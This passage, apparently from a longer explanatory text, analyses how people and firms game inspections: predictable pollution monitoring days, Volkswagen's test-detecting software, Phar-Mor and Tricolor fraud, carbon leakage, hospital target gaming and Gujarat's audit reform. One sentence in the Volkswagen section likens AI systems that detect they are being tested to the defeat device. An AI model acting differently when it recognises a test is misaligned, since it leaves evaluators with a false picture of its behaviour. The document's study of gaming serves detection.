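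Some of the workers who did not respond to checking may have been dishonest, because someone who invents the same number of pledges every week responds no more than someone who invents none. Still, the result means that the inspection arithmetic describes only some of the people it is applied to. With a fine of 4g, a secret inspection deters no rational cheaters. But if half of a supervisor's staff are rational cheaters and the other half would never throw a parcel, the supervisor still gets careful work from the second half.

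### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence on predictable inspection comes from air quality monitoring in the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the tiny solid and liquid particles in the air, and uses readings from local monitoring sites to decide whether each county meets them. The EPA classifies a county that fails as "nonattainment". Factories there then face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and the federal government can withhold highway funding if the problem persists.

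Most particulate monitors have traditionally drawn air through a filter, which a technician must collect and a laboratory weigh. To save money, the EPA let many sites run on only one day in six, and each year it published the next year's dates on its website. Between 2001 and 2013, 42 per cent of monitors followed this schedule, 33 per cent ran one day in three and 22 per cent ran every day. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year on the one-in-six schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. Keeping roughly 600 sites on the cheaper schedule therefore saves about $12 million a year.

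The monitors run only every sixth day, so they cannot show whether pollution differs on the other five. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) instead used a NASA satellite's readings from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much the particles in the air dim the sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days in the 10-kilometre squares around 1,193 monitoring sites. Monitored days fall on each day of the week in turn and in every season, so hardly anything apart from the monitoring should make them different.

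The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution on monitored days, which came every sixth day. Pollution stayed about the same over the five unmonitored days, then dropped abruptly on the monitored one. The drop is about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends.

Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. The air around sites that ran every day was no cleaner on the calendar's dates than on others. There was also no gap around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the one-in-six calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit in the outdoor air. The most convincing test involved 490 sites that closed during the period. The gap around them was about 2.1 per cent while they were running and disappeared after they closed, even though the calendar continued and the satellite still passed over on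 the same dates. These tests make it unlikely that a quirk of the satellite or the weather caused the gap.

The average gap of 1.6 per cent is probably too small to matter for most counties. But the gap was more than 7 per cent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and there was almost none when its air had recently been good. People seem to have acted on the calendar mainly when a bad reading could have consequences for them.

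The annual limit at the time was 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Suppose a county's monitor averages 14.5 and the satellite's percentages also hold at ground level. With a gap of 1.6 per cent, the true average over all six days is about 14.7, which is within the limit. With a gap of 7 per cent, it is about 15.3, and the county passes when it should fail. The satellite's percentages are only an approximate guide to ground level, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment of the day, while a monitor samples the air at one point on the ground over 24 hours.

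After a site closed, pollution rose on what had been its monitored days and changed little on the rest. So people seem to have cut some pollution one day in six without moving it to the other five, much as with the announced inspection in the hard case. But this meant that the readings no longer represented the unmonitored days.

### Who was gaming the calendar

Zou doubts that the factories acted alone. A county's result depends on everyone in it, so a single factory gains little by cutting back unless others do too. Local governments share the penalties and have last month's readings, which factories usually lack.

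Many local agencies issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou links them to a fall of 1.5 to 3 per cent in daily traffic. But agencies issued them on only about 1 per cent of days, and Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of the warnings. That is too few to explain much of the pollution gap, but it suggests that some officials had the calendar in mind.

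Industry probably also played a part. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, whose plants ran at about 60 per cent of capacity and so had room to shift production between days. There was no such link with power plants. They emit more particles, but many run around the clock and would find it expensive to slow down every sixth day. This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a sawmill shifting production to suit the monitoring schedule.

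Random monitoring dates would be the natural remedy, but they are awkward in practice because technicians and laboratories need to plan their work. If the EPA drew up a random list at the start of each year, local officials might pass it on to polluters. More frequent monitoring looks more promising. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, though Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor.

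### The Inspector General's report

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) used newer data and found larger gaps. It covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Instead of raw satellite readings, it used a model that combines satellite data, ground readings and weather to estimate daily fine-particle levels. Estimated pollution was about 4 per cent higher when daily sites were offline and about 9 per cent higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive.

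The analysts also examined 877 sites individually. At 173 of them, the air was significantly worse when the site was offline. Correcting for the gap would put 31 of these sites over the current annual limit of 9 micrograms. That is 18 per cent of the 173 and about 3.5 per cent of all the sites examined. The analysts found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

The 4 per cent gap at daily sites is compatible with Zou's finding of no gap there, because the two analyses compare different days. Zou tested whether the air at sites meant to run every day was cleaner on the dates in the one-in-six calendar. Daily sites run on other dates too, so nobody nearby had a reason to behave differently on those in the calendar. The Inspector General's analysts compared days when a daily site produced a reading with days when it failed to. A daily site can go offline because of a breakdown,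 maintenance or a decision by its operators. If operators switched monitors off on dirty days, this would produce a gap that Zou's test could not detect, but so would a wildfire that filled the air with smoke and cut off the power.

The site-by-site results give little reason to think that daily sites generally miss dirty days. Of 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly worse air when they were offline and 24 had significantly worse air when they were running. Of 423 intermittent sites, by contrast, 151 had worse air when offline and only 17 had worse air when running.

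Even for intermittent sites, the 9 per cent figure needs some caution, because it is more than 30 times Zou's estimate for sites on the same schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General acknowledges that its national comparison controlled only for whether a site was running and included days with wildfires or other exceptional events. The model also uses readings from ground monitors, so its estimates might shift when a monitor goes offline even if the air does not change. Zou's study has controls and placebo tests, which make it the better guide to whether the monitoring schedule changes behaviour. The newer report is more useful for identifying sites to investigate further.

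The Office of Inspector General recommended that the EPA restrict the calendar to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly screen monitoring sites against other sources of data. The EPA agreed to both, but replied that its own analyses, which it did not share with the Office, did not support the report's claims. In December 2024, while the evaluation was still under way, the EPA committed to releasing future calendars only to those who needed to know. It also promised a screening tool for fine particles by 30 January 2026.

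Restricting the calendar may not achieve much. State and local agencies still receive it because they run the monitors, and Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments. The schedule also remains a regular cycle, so anyone who learns one date can work out the rest by counting three or six days at a time.

Screening deals with the problem more directly, because satellites and models give a second measure for the days when a monitor is off. The spread of continuous monitors, which take readings automatically, should help too. Only 20 per cent of fine-particle sites ran intermittently in 2023, down from 58 per cent in 2014. Cost has also become less of an obstacle. By January 2025 a continuous monitor averaged about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for a filter-based one.

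Polluters can game continuous monitoring in a different way if they see the readings as they come in. In 2017 Texas gave a company air monitor data at five-minute intervals. According to a news report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants the same kind of access, and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. With live readings, a polluter can find out by trial and error which changes lower the reading, without needing to know when the monitor is running.

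Industry representatives, however, told the EPA that tracking monitoring dates and adjusting production to suit them would not be worth the cost. This is easy to believe of a power station, but less so of a half-idle sawmill. The small average gap is consistent with most companies ignoring the monitoring schedule most of the time.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Inspecting on random days works only if the agent cannot tell when an inspection has begun. If the depot supervisor walked the floor on random days instead of watching recordings, a worker could throw parcels until she came through the door, and she would see careful work on every visit.

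Volkswagen built its diesel cars to detect when they were being tested. American regulators certify new models with a laboratory test that follows a fixed procedure. The company's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". A car on laboratory rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens for long on a road.

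In a joint announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, EPA and the California Air Resources Board alleged that Volkswagen had fitted four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected a test. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

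In Zou's counties, people had to look up the monitoring dates and then make an effort to cut pollution, and on average they cut it by very little. Volkswagen's cars were the limiting case of a monitoring gap, since their software detected the test from its conditions and switched the car's behaviour automatically. The cars would have kept passing even if regulators had repeated the same procedure every day, at random hours and without warning. A larger fine for failing the test would not have helped either, just as it does not help when the inspection day is announced. AI systems that pick up signs that they are being tested pose a similar problem.

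Regulators discovered the software because researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested Volkswagen diesels on the road in 2014. The results raised questions about the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the EPA and California then demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests. The road tests worked as a second measure because the software could not distinguish them from ordinary driving.

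## Moving the problem to places nobody inspects

Suppose the parcel company now runs several depots, and the supervisor can inspect only some of them. Her staff have at least four ways to keep a problem out of her reports:

- *Booking a shortfall elsewhere.* Parcels have gone missing, and a manager records them as present at a depot she will not visit.
- *Showing one asset to several overseers.* Two customers each ask to see the pallet they are paying to store, and the manager shows both of them the same pallet.
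- *Moving the activity.* The rough sorting goes to a depot where nobody checks for damage.
- *Holding cases outside the count.* The company promises to sort every parcel within four hours of its entering the building, so on busy days the vans wait in the yard.

All four depend on the fourth condition, that moving a problem out of sight is easier for the agent than solving it, but they need different remedies. More visits would uncover the missing parcels, but a customer could inspect his pallet every day without learning that someone else had a claim on it.

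Goods, loans, factory output and patients also move for ordinary reasons, so a case for gaming needs evidence both that something moved and that it moved because of what the overseer counted.

### Phar-Mor's other 296 stores

Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain, grew from one shop in Ohio to 300 stores under its founder, Mickey Monus. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001), it was selling goods for less than it paid for them. For several years its chief financial officer and some of his staff hid the losses, largely by recording stock that did not exist.

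False stock raises reported profit because shops calculate the cost of what they sold by adding the year's purchases to the stock they had at the start and subtracting what is left at the end. Suppose a store starts with $1 million of stock, buys $5 million more and has $0.8 million left. The goods it sold cost $5.2 million, so if it took in $5 million, it lost $0.2 million. If the books show $1.3 million left instead, the calculated cost falls to $4.7 million and the store reports a profit of $0.3 million.

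The next year opens with $0.5 million of stock that isn't there, which pushes up that year's costs. To report the same profit again on the same trading, the company has to show $1 million of false stock. The amount of false stock grows every year unless the business recovers.

Phar-Mor's auditors watched the stock count in only four stores, and they told the company months in advance which four. Executives fully stocked those stores and recorded nonexistent stock at the other 296. The fraud caused losses of at least half a billion dollars.

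The advance notice did far more to hide the fraud than the small sample did, even though the sample covered only four of 300 stores, or 1.3 per cent. With false stock in 296 stores, a single surprise visit to a store chosen at random would have had a 98.7 per cent chance of reaching one of them. Four such visits would have missed the fraud only if they had all been to the four honest stores, a chance of about one in 331 million.

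Executives who expected surprise visits might have put the false stock in fewer stores. If a share *p* of stores contain false stock, *n* random visits will find at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 10 per cent of stores contained false stock, auditors making four visits would have about a 34 per cent chance of catching the fraud, and they would need about 29 visits for a 95 per cent chance. If only three stores contained false stock, four visits would give them a 4 per cent chance.

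However, false stock is easier to notice when it is concentrated in fewer stores. If the chain needed $300 million of it, spreading it over nearly all the stores would add about $1 million to each. Using only 30 stores would add $10 million to each, and using three would add $100 million to each. Auditors who visited the stores with the most recorded stock, instead of choosing at random, would soon find a drugstore recorded as holding $100 million of goods.

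An auditor who visits the right store can still miss false stock there, because he doesn't check everything. The Journal of Accountancy describes managers who follow the auditor around, note which items he counts and later inflate the figures for the items he didn't count. Others stack up empty boxes that nobody opens.

The auditors never found the fraud. It came to light after a travel agent who booked flights for a basketball league Monus had founded received a $75,000 cheque drawn on Phar-Mor's account. She thought this odd and showed the cheque to an investor she knew.

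The finance staff kept two sets of books, which rules out an honest mistake caused by theft or miscounting in the stores. Monus went to prison for five years. The chief financial officer, who had not profited personally, was sentenced to 33 months, and the audit firm lost more than $300 million in civil judgments.

### One loan on several lists

Tricolor was a Texas company that sold used cars, mostly to people with poor credit, and lent customers the money to buy them. It financed this by borrowing from banks and selling bonds, with the car loans as collateral. If Tricolor failed to repay a bank, the bank could collect the car buyers' payments instead. Tricolor filed for bankruptcy in September 2025.

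That December, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025) that Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only about $1.4 billion. Prosecutors allege that Tricolor created the $800 million gap by pledging the same loans to more than one lender and by altering the data on near-worthless loans so that they seemed to meet the lenders' requirements.

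Double-pledging is hard to catch when each bank checks only its own collateral. Suppose a company owns 100 car loans of equal size and pledges numbers 1 to 80 to one bank and numbers 21 to 100 to another. Either bank could phone every borrower on its list and find 80 genuine loans, with no sign that 60 of them were also pledged to the other bank. If the company then went bankrupt, the two banks together could recover at most 62.5 per cent of what they thought was safe, because the company had pledged 160 loans but owned only 100.

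In the notation of the first section, each bank's observation O(*s*) is the same whether or not the company has promised the loans to someone else. The two observations together do distinguish the honest state from the dishonest one, because 60 loan numbers appear on both lists. Phar-Mor's auditors could have caught its fraud by themselves by choosing their visits better, but each of these banks would have needed the other's records.

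Jerome Kollar, Tricolor's chief financial officer, and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, pleaded guilty in December 2025. David Goodgame, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty on 24 June 2026 and told the judge, "I knew that Tricolor was deceiving and defrauding the banks", according to Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*.

Daniel Chu, the founder and chief executive, denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors expanded the charges against him in June, and he pleaded not guilty to the new ones. His lawyers say the case depends on the word of Kollar, who has every incentive to implicate him and has admitted destroying records. *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the judge had kept the trial date of 19 October 2026 but asked both sides to hold 1 February 2027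 in reserve. *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* (Law360) reports that the court has since refused to dismiss the lead charge of running a criminal enterprise.

In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil suit against three former executives of Tricolor. The SEC alleges that the company pledged the same loans to several lenders and bond deals at once and left investors owed about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). It also alleges that Tricolor packed its bond pools with dead loans (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*).

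The guilty pleas are good evidence that the fraud happened, because a paperwork delay would not explain why executives admitted to defrauding the banks. A loan could appear on two lists innocently, for instance if one bank has not yet released it when the next takes it on. The dollar figures and Chu's role were still allegations in August.

Tricolor may not be the only case. Prosecutors have also charged the founder of First Brands, a car-parts supplier that went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations that it, too, had pledged the same collateral for several loans.

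### Emissions that left California

An agent can also move the harmful activity itself, which may be legal. At the start of 2013, California began enforcing a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. The state caps total emissions and issues permits, some free and some at auction, and a plant that emits more than its free permits allow must buy more. The system covers power stations and industrial plants in California that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. If a company owns refineries in both California and Texas, the system does not cover the one in Texas, although a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally from either place.

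Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, examined whether companies responded by emitting more elsewhere. They used data from 2010 to 2015 on 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies. They compared the change in emissions at affected plants from before to after 2013 with the change at other plants over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of other changes in those years, such as the recovery from the financial crisis.

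They also separated "financially constrained" companies, which found it hard or expensive to raise outside money, from unconstrained ones. The constrained companies cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants in other states. At their plants in other states, emissions rose by 29 per cent relative to plants whose owners had no operations in California. These companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent. The unconstrained companies made no detectable change in either place. The published version, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), reaches the same conclusions.

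Over three years, for example, one large oil company that had campaigned against the rule cut emissions by 8 per cent at one of its largest Californian refineries and raised them by more than 10 per cent at some of its largest refineries in other states, including Louisiana and Texas.

Differences between companies are a fairly direct test of the fourth condition. Constrained companies mostly shifted emissions to plants that did similar work and had idle capacity, where producing more required little new investment. Zou suspected something similar of half-idle wood-product plants, which could move production between days. Constrained companies were also more likely to shift emissions if they had spent little on cleaner technology before the rule.

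Companies with plenty of money seem not to have moved or reduced their emissions. Bartram and colleagues suggest that permits were too cheap to deter them. So a company gains from moving a problem only if that costs less than both solving it and paying the penalty.

Companies also move production because of wages, local demand or ageing equipment, and much of the study's design addresses these explanations. The researchers measured each company's financial constraints at least three years before the rule took effect, so the rule could not have caused them. They compared each plant with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between plants, such as maximum capacity. They also controlled for each industry's year-to-year changes and for each company's size, profitability and debt. An industry-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But nobody assigned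 the financial constraints at random, and a boom that favoured these particular companies' plants outside California would still look like relocation.

The rise in total emissions is harder to explain than the shift, because moving production between equally dirty plants does not change the total. If the study's percentages applied directly, a constrained company that emitted 100 tonnes in California and 600 tonnes elsewhere would cut 33 tonnes in California and add 174 tonnes elsewhere. The percentages apply only roughly, because they come from different comparisons. The company's total would rise by 20 per cent, close to the study's highest estimate, but its other plants would add more than five times what it cut in California.

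Bartram and colleagues found that the shift came from changes in how much the plants produced, not in how efficiently they produced it, so dirtier plants are probably not the explanation. These companies may also have been expanding for other reasons, or the estimate may be too high. The evidence that emissions moved is stronger than the evidence that the carbon market increased them.

The plants reported these emissions to the EPA, as plants across the country do, and the researchers got their data from those reports. California's officials could have looked up the increase in Texas, but they had no power to charge for it.

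### Patients kept in ambulances

In the early 2000s the British government told English hospitals that patients should spend no more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The target counted towards each hospital's published star rating, and managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent longer than four hours in A&E. Between April and June 2004, 5.3 per cent did, according to official figures.

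Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals improved these figures without improving care. One was to keep patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Their source is a 2003 report by the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate. If an ambulance arrived at 2 pm and the patient went in at 3.30 and left at 7, she had spent five hours at the hospital, but only three and a half counted.

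The ambulance queues caused the hospital little difficulty because separate organisations, the ambulance trusts, supplied the vehicles and crews. The queues instead affected whoever needed an ambulance next. Bevan and Hood say they may have delayed help for seriously ill people, and cite one fatal case.

Ambulances also queue when a department is simply full, but the inspectorate's account of why the patients were waiting points to gaming. Bevan and Hood do not estimate how many hospitals deliberately kept patients outside or how many patients were affected, so the scale of the practice is unknown. They compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where hospitals had no star ratings, for operations but not for ambulance queues, where the comparison could have helped separate the effect of the target from ordinary crowding.

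In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Waiting in ambulances could account for some of that gap, but so could faulty memories, poor record-keeping or other kinds of gaming. At least part of the improvement in waiting times was probably real, since the National Audit Office found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

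The best-documented harm occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate.

Ambulance trusts had a target too, which was to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some trusts met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns. Suppose a trust receives 800 urgent calls from towns and 200 from rural areas:

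| | Town calls reached in time | Rural calls reached in time | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the move | 560 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 66% |
| After the move | 720 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 75% |

The move gets an ambulance to ninety more people in time, so a manager with no target might have made the same decision. But the overall figure does not show that 170 of the 200 rural patients now wait too long, up from 100 before, which matters to anyone who thinks rural patients deserve a similar service. Even knowing the manager's motives fully would not settle whether the move was gaming, because that depends on whether the goal is to reach as many people as possible or to serve everyone fairly.

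### Comparing records across overseers

In each of these cases, someone could have exposed the move by comparing records from different places, a check that accountants call reconciliation.

| Case | Records to compare | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phar-Mor | Stock, sales and shipping costs for the whole chain | Stock grows faster than sales, and shipping costs fall relative to stock |
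| Tricolor | The loan lists of all its lenders | The same loan is on two lists |
| California's carbon market | One company's emissions in every state | A fall in California comes with a rise elsewhere |
| Ambulance queues | The ambulance's arrival time and the patient's entry time | A long gap between the two |

Phar-Mor's auditors could have done this on their own. Executives could keep false stock out of any particular store, but not out of the company's totals, because its purpose was to increase them. The auditors could also have asked how a company that sold goods below cost was making money. The Journal of Accountancy suggests that they may have believed the flattering press coverage of Monus. They also had a reason not to ask, because he was a paying client.

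The main difficulty for lenders is that they compete with one another and hold confidential information about borrowers. They could still find duplicates by sending their lists of pledged loans to a trusted third party that reports only the loans that appear more than once. Every lender would have to take part, because a company could otherwise pledge its loans a second time to a lender outside the scheme. Each loan would also need an identifier that the company cannot change, or the company could give one loan two numbers and make it look like two loans.

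Even a perfect match between lenders' lists would miss a worthless loan that a company had made to look sound and pledged only once. Comparing lists could therefore have revealed only part of Tricolor's alleged $800 million shortfall. To find the rest, someone would have had to check the company's original records. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Chu said in a secretly recorded call in August 2025 that it would be "a problem" if an auditor came and asked Tricolor to "pull this up on your screen".

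Overseers also need a reason to look. Investors who had bought Tricolor's bonds sued JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third, which had helped to sell them, alleging that the banks ignored signs of fraud because they were earning millions of dollars in fees. A judge dismissed the case and had not publicly explained why by early July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The three banks had also lent to Tricolor and suffered heavy losses. JPMorgan wrote off $170 million, and its chief executive admitted that the bank had made mistakes. Carelessness seems more likely than collusion, because banks that knew of the fraud would be unlikely to leave so much of their own money at risk.

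Comparing records is not enough in California's case, because only a regulator with power over every state could charge a company for its total emissions.

The ambulance queues should have been the easiest problem to fix, because the hospitals and ambulance trusts belonged to the same health service, and starting the four-hour clock when the ambulance arrived would have removed the reason to keep patients outside. But the government judged itself and the hospitals by the same waiting times, so ministers who wanted to announce shorter waits had little reason to look for patients held in ambulances. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious observer might see the lack of any systematic audit as a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal.

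## When the party being measured supplies the evidence

Phar-Mor's auditors told the company which stores they would visit, but they watched the stock counts there themselves. Many overseers never observe what they are measuring that directly. The pollution board of Gujarat, a state in western India, supervises about 20,000 factories and relies partly on readings from people the factories hire, so the factories help decide what the board sees.

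Suppose the supervisor at the parcel depot wants a log of every parcel a worker breaks. A careless worker could falsify the log by writing 10 when he broke 300. He could choose when to record, keeping an honest log on quiet days and none on busy ones. He could choose which results to show, logging every shift but handing in only his best week. If the supervisor insists that someone else do the counting, the worker could choose or pay the inspector.

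Only falsifying requires a false entry. A log kept only on quiet days can be accurate for every parcel, so the overseer could check every line and still be wrong about the month. Choosing the inspector helps the worker only if the inspector then falsifies, skips or selects for him, but the inspector's report carries a signature that looks independent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent his findings to the plant and the pollution board. The High Court, which set up the scheme, tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose his certificate.

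These safeguards did not make anyone trust the reports. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues interviewed auditors and plants and were told that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of 24,000 rupees. Textile plants were by far the most common kind, and sampling one properly cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The board considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to get the scheme abolished because the board did not follow up on the reports, but they lost.

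The researchers and the board then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a random half of the plants, they changed the rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever he reported.
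- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, repeat inspections of cases that an auditor had already reported on. They covered a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

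The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, without having told the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what someone else found at the same plants:

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
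| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, then, auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The new rules cut that by about four-fifths.

The back-checks found no cluster of readings just below the limit, meaning between 75 and 100 per cent of it. Such a cluster could have appeared innocently if plants had saved money by cleaning up just enough to pass. Instead, 59 per cent of the back-checks' particulate readings at plants under the old system were over the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass by default than to measure and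 document a very low reading, which would have made some clean plants look dirtier than they were.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while back-checkers came unannounced, so some plants may really have been cleaner when the auditor came, much as the air was cleaner on the dates in the public monitoring calendar that Zou studied. But temporary clean-ups probably don't explain most of the gap between audits and back-checks, because the gap was much smaller at plants under the new system, which also knew when their auditor was coming and had more reason to clean up for the day.

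Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

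The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants had become less dirty, but most of them were still breaking the law. The board's penalties explain this, since plants a little over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened to close a plant or had its power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

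The estimated average fall depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants. Pollution therefore fairly clearly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain.

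### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers applied random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been gradually falling, presumably because they were cleaning up. When the bonus began, their reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump, but only if it affected just one group of plants.

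Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at plants that had recently had a surprise back-check, even though the checks did not affect their pay. They had probably realised that someone might check their other reports too. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, whatever the back-checks found. Without back-checks, an auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing readings. Random assignment alone would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

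Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Monitors that stop when bad air is forecast

In September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days, causing long traffic jams. The closure turned out to be political revenge. Meanwhile, a fine-particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

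In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether this monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air, rather than trying to establish what had happened that week. The state governments that run the monitors have good reason to want their counties to meet EPA standards. A monitor can typically miss up to 25 per cent of its required days each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming that they were like the rest. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows when to expect a bad day.

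For example, suppose a county has 13 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air on 325 days of the year and 35 on the other 40 days. Its true average is 15.4, above an annual limit of 15. If the monitor is off on the 40 bad days, the recorded average is 13 and the county passes. Every reading the agency submitted is correct, and it has used less than half of its allowance for missing days.

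Mu and colleagues used pollution alerts to infer when officials expected high pollution. The Jersey City monitor normally produced data on 88 per cent of days. In the weeks surrounding 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by about 10 percentage points. On the days of the alerts and the days before them, it fell by about 29 points. To test whether the weekly drop could be due to chance, the researchers picked 21 false alert dates at random and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4 per cent of these trials produced a weekly change as large as the real one.

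They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Chance alone would make about 68 of them look suspicious at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But there were more low p-values than chance would produce, and suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test took no account of location. Monitors in counties that had failed a federal standard were 64 per cent more likely to look suspicious than others in the same state. These results are consistent with the Inspector General's finding that daily sites as a group do not miss dirty days, because only a minority of monitors seem to be involved.

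EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that this does not fit the data, since the monitors then missed the peak that the maintenance was meant to prepare them for. Maintenance is also hard to reconcile with the pattern across counties, unless agencies in the counties with the most to lose also schedule it worse. But no one has shown that any particular official switched off a monitor to hide pollution.

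The EPA could remove much of the incentive to skip readings on dirty days, without proving intent, by filling gaps in the data with estimates instead of ignoring them. Mu and colleagues used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate fine-particle levels on 39 per cent of the missing days. At the suspicious monitors, the missing days included more very dirty ones than the recorded days did. In the 2026 version of the study, Mu and colleagues also consider using satellite data.

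### What happened when China automated its readings

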